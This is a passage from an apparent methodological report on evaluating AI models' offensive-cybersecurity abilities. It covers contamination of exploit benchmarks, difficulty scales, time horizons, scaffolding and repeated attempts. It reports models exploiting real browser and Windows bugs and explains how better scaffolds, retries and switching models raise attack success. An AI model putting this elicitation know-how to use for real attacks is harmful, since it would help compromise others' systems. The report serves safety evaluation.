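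OpenAI found that Astra used its memory of a bug in one ExploitBench task. The task supplied a V8 bug catalogued in 2023, but Astra failed to build a working exploit from it. Astra then recalled another bug, catalogued in 2024, and used that one to run arbitrary code. This worked because the task ran an old version of V8 that still contained the second bug. Recalling a known bug, like looking up a write-up, could help an attacker against outdated software, but it is weak evidence of skill with zero-days.

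The change in scoring, rather than memory, could account for much of the fall from 100% to 39.0%. A model that completed 15 of the 16 steps on every bug but never achieved code execution would score 94% on ExploitBench and zero on the newer version.

Repeated attempts matter too. A score of 39.0% on 20 bugs corresponds to 7.8 bugs, so it is presumably an average over several attempts at each. If Astra had a 39% chance of success in every attempt at every bug, it would succeed at least once in five independent attempts on about 92% of the bugs:

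1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 0.92

For Sol, the same calculation turns 11.5% into about 46%. These are upper limits, because a model probably succeeds almost every time on some bugs and never on others. Still, pooling five attempts can raise a score a great deal without any memorization.

The newer tasks may also be harder. They include 13 recent official Chrome releases, and Google may have strengthened V8's defences before those came out. The bugs may also be more difficult. OpenAI warns that some of the bugs may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so even a perfect exploit developer might not reach 100%.

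Astra's lead over Sol did not come from memory alone. Astra stayed ahead on bugs that became public after its training data ended, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. It also scored 88.0% to Sol's 55.9% on SRE-Bench, whose programs are private.

Astra's lead over Sol grew, though, from 21.5 to 27.5 percentage points, and its score went from 1.3 times Sol's to 3.4 times. Part of the change may be because Astra had already reached the old test's maximum score. The new figures are also imprecise because they come from only 20 bugs. Astra's success rate on similar bugs could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

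To isolate the effect of memory, testers would need old and new bugs of matched difficulty, one scoring rule, and models with different training cutoffs. If two models did equally well on bugs that neither had seen, but one did much better on bugs that only it had seen, memory would be the likely cause. OpenAI's comparison lacks this control because most of the 41 older bugs were probably public before both models' cutoffs.

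### Flaws with no public solution

Researchers can also avoid published answers by testing models on flaws that are not public. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) did this in five software environments. Four involve flaws they had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched when the tests ran. For the fifth, they constructed a variant of a protocol.

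In a separate part of the study, they gave three models 209 disclosed memory-safety bugs. GPT-5.5 attacked 201 of them successfully, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 and GPT-5.3-Codex attacked 161, which is a range of 77% to 96%. Average attack scores in the nonpublic environments were much lower:

| Model | Average attack score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.600 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.533 |
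| Kimi K3 | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 |
| OpenAI model accessed through Daybreak Blue | 0.133 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.044 |

These two sets of results are not directly comparable, partly because none of the three models in the first set appears in the second. An attack on a disclosed bug passes if the input reproduces the observable signs of the exploit and fails otherwise. The nonpublic tasks award partial credit under their own rules, so Opus 5's score of 0.600 does not mean that it succeeded 60% of the time. Heldt and colleagues also chose software that they knew well, and the average attack score ranged from 0.190 in one environment to 0.603 in another. They say that comparing the two sets cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of task difficulty, scoring and the choice of systems.

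Refusals may have lowered some of the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, which does well on public exploit tests, surprisingly came far behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A company's safeguards can cause such a result. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, the filters stopped every exploit attempt, 88.2% of them before the model used any tools.

Heldt and colleagues mention removing runs that a provider had blocked only for a separate set of cryptography tasks, and they don't report how many refusals occurred in the nonpublic environments. Some of their results suggest that refusals don't fully explain the low OpenAI scores. The model they reached through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for security work, scored no better than Sol, and Opus 5, another commercial model with safeguards, came first. But without a count of refusals, the low OpenAI scores are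 poor evidence about either ability or contamination.

The high scores are more informative. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 earned more than half of the available credit on flaws with no public solution, so models can evidently carry out attacks of this kind without published answers. Heldt and colleagues caution that a flaw can be absent from public sources and still appear in a model's training data.

### Canary strings

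Private flaws are scarce, so benchmark designers also use easier ways to limit or detect exposure. One is the canary string, a unique piece of text that a designer puts in a test's files. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model reproduces the string, it was very probably trained on the test's files.

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, notes that this works only if developers know about the string and act on it. A developer who wanted to inflate a score could ignore it.

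When a model reproduces a string, it may still be unclear which files the model saw. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses the same string in its public repository and its private tasks. Under the test's rules, reproducing the string indicates a leak of the private tasks only if the model's developers never had access to the repository, which outsiders can hardly establish. Using a separate string for the private tasks would avoid this problem.

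A model can also train on a test without being able to reproduce its canary. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), researchers planted secrets in a model's training data and tried to extract them. Their success depended heavily on how the surrounding text presented the secret and how late in training it appeared. A few copies very late in training could leave a stronger trace than many more earlier.

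The main weakness of a canary string in tests of exploitation is that it marks only the benchmark's own files. A browser maker's patch and a contest player's write-up do not contain the string, and either could give a model most of what it needs to solve a task.

### Rewritten tasks

A designer can also change a public task so that a memorised solution no longer fits. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a tool that rewrites the code of a puzzle without changing what it does. They applied it to 16 Python puzzles, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF, and ran nine models in 13 configurations. Each version in the table received 1,040 attempts:

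| Version of the puzzle | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Useless code and comments added | 64.0% |
| New names, with useless code and comments added | 55.7% |
| Code scrambled by an obfuscation tool (12 versions) | 22.9% to 28.8% |

Renaming barely changed the results, so the models did not depend on recognising familiar names. They may still have remembered the method, which would work equally well on the renamed code.

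The larger drops don't measure memory either, because heavy rewriting gave the models more work, and even a model with no memory of the originals would have done worse. In 97.9% of failed runs, the model used up its allowance of 200,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Only 1.1% of failures came from repeated wrong flags.

The results for scrambled code are evidence against one kind of contamination, memorised flags. Scrambling preserves what the program does, so the correct flag should stay the same. A model that recognised the task and had memorised its flag could have submitted it however unreadable the code was, yet success was rare. Three of the 16 puzzles require little more than running a supplied program, and models solved these in nearly every version. These three account for about 19 percentage points of the success rate on scrambled code, which leaves very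 little for the other 13. Most solutions to the original puzzles therefore probably did not come from remembered flags.

Tasks can also be rewritten automatically when a test starts. The system described in *VAST* (Wan, 2026) changes surface details each time it resets a task. Wan calls this a mitigation but does not treat it as proof that the tasks resist contamination, because the study did not measure memorisation.

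Some designers keep public bugs unchanged but ask a new question about them. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known flaw in a software component affects a particular project that uses it. Security experts labelled the 75 cases, and the researchers removed each project's version history so that agents could not find later fixes in it. The researchers found no meaningful evidence that models had memorised the source material. This is a good way to reuse public bugs, but it does not require agents to exploit them.

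*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to exploitation. An agent must demonstrate a specific ability, such as reading a value from a randomly chosen place in memory. Copying a fixed public exploit is therefore not enough, although a model may still remember how the bug works.

### Training-cutoff dates

A more direct check is to compare a model's results on bugs that became public before its training cutoff with its results on later ones. A large drop on the later bugs suggests that memory helped with the earlier ones, provided that the two groups are otherwise similar.

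The published checks have found little effect, but some were too small to detect one. *SEC-bench* (2025) compared 15 bugs from before the cutoff with 15 from after it. GPT-4o patched one more of the newer bugs than of the older ones, and a Claude Haiku model patched one fewer. With groups this small, a model that solved one newer bug would need to solve seven older ones for the difference to be significant under a standard test. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) reports that the much larger CyberGym also showed no statistical difference, which is stronger evidence. But CyberGym requires only a crash, and memory of a complete exploit might help more in tests that require one.

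*Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested agents that filter out false alarms from a bug-finding tool. On five projects with bugs from 10 to 12 months after the cutoff, an agent scored 95.5% on a measure that combines missed bugs and false alarms. The researchers also gave three models only the case names from a public test set and asked which cases contained a flaw. The models were right 49.8% to 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing, so they had evidently not memorised the labels. However, filtering false alarms is much easier than writing an exploit.

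For exploitation, there are often too few recent bugs to compare. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* has 16 post-cutoff combinations of agent, model and task in each test setting, but they involve only three distinct bugs. A combined success rate would count the same bugs repeatedly and would not separate the effect of their age from the effects of their difficulty and operating system. Cutoff dates can also be unreliable. The developer of one model in that study gave no cutoff date, and Angulo and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify the dates that developers do give.

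A success on a bug from after the model's cutoff is useful evidence even without a comparison group. The V8 bug that GPT-5.4 exploited in ExploitGym, with the standard defences off, was first reported after the model's cutoff. The Windows bugs that Mythos Preview exploited were also newer than its training data. If the stated dates are right, neither model could have learned solutions to these bugs in training.

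The bugs from June to August 2026 can enter the training data of any model with a later cutoff, so OpenAI will have to keep replacing them to avoid contamination. Each new set may be easier or harder than the last, so a change in scores could be due to a difference in the bugs as much as in the model.

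## How task difficulty is calibrated

When evaluators replace leaked bugs with new ones, they need to know whether the new set is as hard as the old one. The problem is larger for anyone who applies a CTF score to real software, because they must assume that difficulty carries over from puzzles to real targets. Evaluators measure difficulty by how long the fastest human team took in a contest, how long an expert would need, which tier experts assign to the task, or how many intermediate steps an agent completes.

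### Times from human contests

Cybench rates a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to submit the flag in the original contest. These times come from contest records rather than opinion. In 2024, they predicted model results well within this one set of puzzles. Zhang and colleagues found that no model working without intermediate questions solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded.

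However, a puzzle's recorded solve time depends on more than its difficulty. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, points out that people usually compete in teams, which may work on several puzzles at once or one after another. If five teammates divide up the puzzles, the time for each may reflect one person's work. If all five work on the same puzzle for 30 minutes, it takes two and a half hours of labour. If they don't start a puzzle until the fourth hour of the contest, its recorded time may include three hours spent on other puzzles.

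The first solve time also depends on how many teams take part. Suppose the median team would need four hours to solve a puzzle, and about two-thirds of teams would take between 1.5 and 11 hours. The fastest of 100 such teams would typically take about 20 minutes and the fastest of 1,000 about ten, so the same puzzle would look about twice as hard in the smaller contest.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that 8,129 teams registered for the 2025 edition of Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse, a contest whose 2024 edition supplied some of the Cybench tasks. The study compared AI agents with the top 1% of teams, a measure that is less affected by the number of entrants than the single fastest time is.

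Contestants know that a solution exists, so contest times also leave out the hours that researchers spend searching code with no exploitable flaw. Those hours may be much of the time they spend looking for real bugs.

Some puzzles that take people a long time may be quick for a model. Peters describes a Cybench task that took the first team to solve it about 7.5 hours. The solution uses a published pair of inputs that defeats a particular piece of mathematics. The team may have spent much of that time finding out that the pair existed, whereas a model might reproduce it from its training data.

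### Tiers of expertise

AISI sorts its CTF tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives these definitions, along with the number of tasks in a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons with older models:

| Tier | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity knowledge, like a data analyst | 18 |
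| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In December 2025, AISI had defined the apprentice level as less than one year of experience. A reader who compared the two publications could easily mistake the new definition for an increase in task difficulty.

Years of experience are a rough measure. Someone who has defended company networks for 15 years may never have exploited a memory flaw, while a student who plays in contests every weekend may have done so many times. A tier also doesn't distinguish a task that requires one clever idea from one that requires two days of careful but routine work, and the routine task might be much easier for a model.

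The tiers also assume that people work without AI agents. In a study by the research organisation RAND, novices and technical users found the harder CTF tasks very difficult, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with no security expertise can now solve all of those tasks using agents. An "expert" label can still help rank tasks by difficulty, but it no longer indicates who could solve them.

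AISI has reported two expert-tier scores for Claude Mythos Preview. Its own post in April 2026 gives 73%. A few weeks later, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an article on AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5, gave 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Neither source explains why the two Mythos Preview scores differ. AISI probably used the same version of Mythos Preview for both, since the two sources report the same results for it on AISI's simulated networks.

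The Decoder also lists 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The smallest number of attempts that could produce all four percentages is 105, which would be 21 tasks with AISI's usual five attempts at each. On a test of that size, 68.6% is 72 successes and 73% would be 77. If the attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so rerunning the test could account for the difference. AISI may also have changed a few tasks.

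Both scores are therefore reasonable estimates, but neither is precise enough to rank the two models. GPT-5.5 leads by three successes if Mythos Preview's score is 68.6%, but trails slightly if that score is 73%.

Experts can also misjudge how long a test will remain hard. AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run.

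Irregular, a security company that helped build AISI's advanced tasks, saw a similar jump in its tests. Leading models scored near zero on its hard tier until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that year, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Later results on current software did not follow the order of difficulty that Irregular's tiers predicted.

### Human working time and the time horizon

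Measuring difficulty in hours of expert work puts every task on a single scale, so evaluators can compare different suites. They can then calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes at a stated reliability. METR, a research non-profit, developed this measure for software engineering. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a time horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

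The calculation comes from exam design, where a common model treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the gap between the student's ability and the difficulty of the question. METR used human working time as the measure of difficulty. In a simple form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has an 80% chance of success when (t/h)^b is 1/4. If h is eight hours and b is 1, this happens at two hours, so the model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two. With the same h, the 80% horizon would be four hours if b were 2 and half an hour if b were 0.5.

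The right reliability level depends on the purpose. An attacker who can easily retry may accept a 50% chance of success or less, but one who would be caught after a single failure needs a much higher chance. AISI mostly reports 80% horizons. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This estimate applies only to tasks like the ones AISI used.

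The human completion times behind these estimates vary in quality. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Peters, a software engineer who ran a study as a personal project, estimated most of the times with heavy AI help. *BRIDGE* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to estimate how many minutes an experienced researcher would need for a Cybench task, with a warning that the labelled difficulty "may not reflect actual time required".

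Different methods can produce very different horizons. In mid-2025, Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models, about a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks. Peters based many of the task time estimates on first solve times and agrees that this may partly explain the low result, since the fastest team takes less time than a typical expert.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, two models from February 2026 had horizons of about three hours. Lyptus estimated that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Peters's best model, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a six-minute horizon. At Lyptus's rate, that would have grown to only about 20 minutes by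 February 2026. The remaining ninefold difference probably comes mostly from how the two studies timed people and ran the models.

The time a task takes people does seem to track how hard it is for AI agents, but only loosely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and finds that tasks that take people longer also take agents more computation, even in the successful run that used the least. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Chance may explain some of these reversals, but they would be uncommon if all the tasks lay on a single scale of difficulty.

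AISI rates tasks by difficulty tier and by how long they take experts, and the two scales rank the hardest tasks differently. Six tasks in its suite take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a limit on computing. But it failed about 29% of its attempts at expert-tier tasks. If both results come from the same set of tasks, GPT-5.5 failed on some tasks that take experts less than eight hours and succeeded on all the longer ones.

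### When a suite runs out of long tasks

A time horizon is most reliable when the suite contains many tasks on both sides of it, including plenty that the model fails. The estimate becomes unstable when few tasks are longer than the horizon. In an invented example, a suite has six tasks of ten hours each and nothing longer. Assuming that b is 1, and ignoring the shorter tasks, the number of long tasks a model solves gives these horizons:

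| Ten-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 4 of 6 | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| 5 of 6 | 50 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 6 of 6 | No upper limit | No upper limit |

Solving five of the six long tasks instead of four multiplies the estimated horizon by 2.5. When the model solves all six, the data fit a horizon of 100 hours about as well as one of 1,000 hours. Repeating each task would not help much, because the suite would still contain only six long tasks, and some of those may be unusually easy for AI.

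AISI is close to this situation. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the long tasks on every attempt. AISI says its tasks are not long enough to show how sharply reliability would fall beyond that point, so it cannot estimate b well for the newest models. It also has few human timings for those six tasks. To keep the horizon measurable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes the models fail more often. METR instead leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when it fits a trend.

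### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon of leading models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Over a year, a horizon grows 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and in May AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

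The 4.7-month doubling time does not depend on any single model, since leaving out one model at a time gave results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software tasks. A doubling time is less sensitive to errors in human timing than the horizon itself. If experts overestimated the time for every task by a factor of two, the horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. But if they overestimated only the long tasks, progress would look faster than it was.

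Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, notes that all of the longer tasks in the earlier study came from CTF contests. The trend for those tasks therefore shows how AI's ability to solve CTF puzzles changed over time.

In a mid-2026 update, AISI estimated the leading models' 80% horizon at roughly two hours with the usual token limit and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million tokens. It also found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. The 14-hour estimate is longer than the 12-hour maximum AISI gave for its tasks in May, so unless AISI had added longer tasks, the estimate was extrapolated from the fitted curve beyond the data. AISI does not appear to have published a newer cyber horizon.

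### Credit for part of a task

Scoring intermediate steps can reveal differences between models that would all fail a pass-or-fail test, as it does in ExploitBench, but only if those steps fairly measure progress.

Steps often differ greatly in difficulty. In an early run on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the best attempt completed 22 of 32 steps (69%). AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). Within weeks, AISI gave the total as 20 hours, so that figure was uncertain too.

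An agent can also succeed without answering every checkpoint question correctly. In one Cybench example, GPT-4o failed to name the file containing a flaw but answered the other four questions correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. Its partial score was four out of five, even though it solved the task. The questions can also help the agent, because some indicate what to look for next.

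DeepRed, a test from Delft University of Technology, shows how much results can differ between suites of CTF tasks. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) give an agent one virtual computer from which it must break into another and take full control. They chose ten target computers of low to moderate difficulty from a public practice site and used published solutions to divide each attack into checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining initial access.

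Ten models were tested in early 2026, with three runs per target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, completing 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the next model reached 22%. In preliminary tests, no agent took full control of any of the ten targets. Meanwhile, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had reached the top of Cybench, whose tasks come from professional-level contests.

Part of the gap is due to the choice of models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues set a price limit and did not test Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. But a gap also appears when the model is the same. OpenAI reported in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 76% on OpenAI's own CTF tasks, yet the model completed about a third of the steps on targets that Al-Kaswan and colleagues call relatively easy.

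The test conditions explain some of this difference. Each DeepRed run stopped after 60 steps, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 on average, so the limit probably cut off many of its attempts. All ten models also used the same simple scaffold. However, more steps alone might not have helped much, because agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some repeated failed commands or started over.

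The format probably affects difficulty too. A Cybench agent usually receives a few files and a clear goal, while a DeepRed agent has to explore a whole computer and keep track of what it finds. Agents did worst on the Fuzzz target, completing 10.1% of the checkpoints. Part of that task is trying long lists of possible folder names, which is routine for a person with the right tool. Agents did best on targets with a familiar pattern of attack, so an "easy" label from a site for human players was a poor guide to what agents would find easy.

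Automatic marking of partial credit adds some error. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used one language model to summarise each run and another to award the checkpoints. Human markers agreed with one another at 0.78 and with the best pair of models at 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement fell below zero whichever model did the marking. A poor summary can evidently omit evidence that the marker needs.

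### Real bugs without a human time

Bugs in production software are hard to place on any of these scales because people who report a flaw rarely publish how many hours they spent on it, and nobody can record a time for undiscovered flaws. An average based only on known bugs would make the search look easier than it is. A bug's age can't substitute for hours spent, because a flaw may survive for 20 years if nobody looks at that part of the code.

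Existing ratings of real bugs mostly measure something other than difficulty. *BountyBench* (2025) selects bugs for their economic impact, but the reward for a bug reflects how much damage it could do as well as how hard it was to find. Severity ratings have the same weakness. Microsoft's ratings of how likely a bug is to lead to an exploit come closer to measuring difficulty, but Mythos Preview gained full control of a Windows machine through a bug that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

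The difficulty of a real target also depends on what the attacker can see. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, tested Mythos Preview with different kinds of access removed. Losing access to the running system hurt results more than losing the source code did, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A single human solve time for that flaw would not reflect this difference.

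According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, Lyptus's study placed tests on real bugs, including CyberGym, on the same time scale as CTF puzzles. This is progress towards a common scale, but CyberGym tests neither discovery nor full exploitation.

A more direct check would be to time several specialists as they developed exploits for a sample of known bugs in browsers and operating systems. Researchers could then test whether a model with an 80% horizon of two hours on puzzles succeeds on 80% of the bugs that took the specialists two hours. If it succeeded on only 20%, then two hours of specialist time would not represent the same difficulty for the model on real bugs as on puzzles, and researchers could estimate the difference. AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities will translate to defended, real-world systems.

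The most serious thresholds also involve tasks far longer than those evaluators have tested. Meta's scenario concerns flaws that a team of experts would take a month or more to find. One person's working month is about 167 hours, roughly 14 times as long as AISI's longest task, and a team's month contains even more hours of work. Suppose a model solves five out of six ten-hour tasks. The horizon formula then gives it a 23% chance of solving a 167-hour task if b is 1, but less than 2% if b is 2. Results from the six shorter tasks cannot show which value of b is more accurate.

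## Scaffolding, tools and computing budget

AISI's estimate of the leading models' 80% horizon rose from about two hours to 14 hours when it gave each attempt 20 times as many tokens. A low score can therefore be due to the test conditions rather than the model's limits. It is evidence of safety only if the fourth premise holds, that the set-up drew out the model's full ability. Evaluators call drawing out this ability "elicitation".

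### What a scaffold adds to a model

A score depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget together. The scaffold determines how much of each command's output the model receives, how many earlier steps it can access and when the run ends. Suppose an agent in the library website puzzle opens a long source file, but the scaffold passes on only the first 500 characters. If the flawed login check comes after that point, the model never receives it and fails, although it might have recognised the flaw at once.

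Four kinds of test condition can produce a zero that says little about the model:

| Condition | How it can cause a failure |
|---|---|
| Tools and instructions | The agent lacks a program that the task requires, or cannot see its earlier work |
| Number of attempts | The agent would succeed on some tries but gets only one |
| Tokens or time | The run ends while the agent is still making progress |
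| Refusals | The model declines the task, or a safety filter blocks it |

### How InterCode-CTF scores rose in 2024

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave the best-known demonstration in December 2024. Its paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, reported a 95% score on InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school puzzles. The previous best was 72%, from EnIGMA, an agent with specially built interactive tools.

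These two scores come from different sets of tasks. EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 tasks, while Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85 with up to five attempts at each. Palisade left out the other 15, most of which depended on unavailable internet resources. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its score on the remaining 85 would be 85%, and Palisade's improvement would be about ten percentage points instead of 23.

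The paper also contains a cleaner comparison, in which one model, GPT-4o, attempts the same 85 tasks under different conditions:

| Set-up | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 26 (31%) |
| Original scaffold, ten attempts | 43 (51%) |
| Improved scaffold, five attempts | 78 (92%) |
| The same, with another model (o1-preview) writing a plan | 81 (95%) |

The original scaffold allowed ten commands, showed the model only its last five steps and cut each output to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Palisade's researchers gave the agent its full history, longer outputs, 30 turns and standard security programs. They also had the model write out its reasoning before each command, a method called ReAct, which they considered the most significant improvement.

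Most of the individual changes the researchers tested had small effects. Without the extra programs, the final agent solved 78 tasks instead of 81, and with ten turns instead of 30, it solved 77. Removing a feature that made the model write its commands in a valid format caused the largest drop from a scaffold change, to 73. The researchers did not test the final agent without ReAct or the full history, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the final score.

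Some of these puzzles may have been in GPT-4o's training data. When the researchers told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though they thought seven of those were simple enough to solve in a step or two. Memorised flags probably don't explain most of the improvement, because GPT-4o could have reproduced them under the original scaffold too.

A few weeks of ordinary engineering therefore raised the score from 31% to above 90%. A developer relying on the first figure would have badly underestimated GPT-4o's ability on these puzzles. Earlier in 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, had raised scores on one part of a Meta security test from 5% to 100%, and on another from 24% to 76%, by changing the agent's design.

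### What scaffolds add to newer models

Developers have since built many of these improvements into their models and products. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think before they answer, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so there is less need for a scaffold to prompt them to do so. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex also manage the history of a long run. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work after its working memory fills up.

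ExploitBench provides a measure of how much the scaffold still matters for exploiting V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Lee first ran nine models in a plain set-up, with identical tools and no help in managing their memory. The models then ran again with coaching, in which the software prompted a model that had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, had used three-quarters of its turns or was about to stop early. Six of the models gave these results:

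| Bugs on which the model gained control inside the sandbox, out of 41 | Plain | Coached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |

Coaching helped GPT-5.5 a great deal and seemed to hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Gemini's coached runs had about three times as many connection failures as its uncoached runs, which ended some of them early, so coaching may not have caused the drop. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 16 bugs with coaching and 18 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

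Lee also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex. It gained control inside the sandbox on 20 bugs, close to the result with coaching, and the average run cost about $10 instead of $51. It achieved code execution on only one bug, where it had already come within one step of doing so in the plain set-up. The better scaffold therefore mainly saved money. Mythos Preview's 18 successes in the plain set-up show that the choice of model mattered much more.

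This is consistent with Palisade's result. Lee's plain set-up already gave models the full source code, debugging tools and 300 turns, so the experiment measured the benefit of improving a good scaffold, whereas Palisade started with a poor one.

Scaffolds can still make a large difference to the newest models' scores on other kinds of task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold on a test of how agents learn to act in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI reports 99.9% with its own scaffold, though the two figures may come from different sets of tasks.

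Differences in scaffolds also make it harder to compare models from different companies. In ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known bugs, Wang and colleagues mostly ran each model in its own developer's coding agent, and they gave Mythos Preview an extra file of instructions. Those choices may partly explain its lead over GPT-5.5.

One solution is to try several scaffolds and report the best result, as the security company Irregular does in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. This suits a safety test, since a capable attacker would also look for the best scaffold. Comparisons between models are fair only if every model gets a similar search, because trying more scaffolds gives a model more chances of a lucky high score.

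### Repeated attempts

If an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving the task at least once in n tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A test that allows one attempt would usually record a failure on this task, although someone who could try ten times would probably succeed. Reaching a 95% chance would take 29 tries.

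The formula applies to a single task. As with Astra's results on recent V8 bugs, putting an average score into it exaggerates the benefit of retrying, sometimes greatly:

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula applied to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, InterCode-CTF | 47% | 62% (ten) | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 31% | 51% (ten) | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7% (four) | 96% |
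| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 99.2% (four) | over 99.9% |

Repeated tries at the same task may not be independent, because a model can make the same mistake each time. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) had ten models scan code for 95 known vulnerabilities, with four scans for each. A statistical model fitted the results much better when it allowed repeated scans to agree more often than independent scans would.

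Switching models can help more than retrying with the same one, because different models fail on different tasks. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 bugs. GPT-5.5 exploited 91 of those and 29 others, bringing the combined total to 186. An attacker with access to several models could therefore do better than any single model's score suggests.

Attackers can retry freely while they develop an exploit on their own copy of the software. A failed attempt uses only time and computing, and success is easy to recognise because the exploit runs the attacker's code. So the best of several attempts is a reasonable measure of ability in this setting.

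Against somebody else's live system, a failed try may crash the service or trigger an alarm. It can also reveal a zero-day to the defenders, who may then patch it. Suppose each try has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of getting the attacker locked out. If d is the chance of being locked out after a failure, the chance of ever succeeding is:

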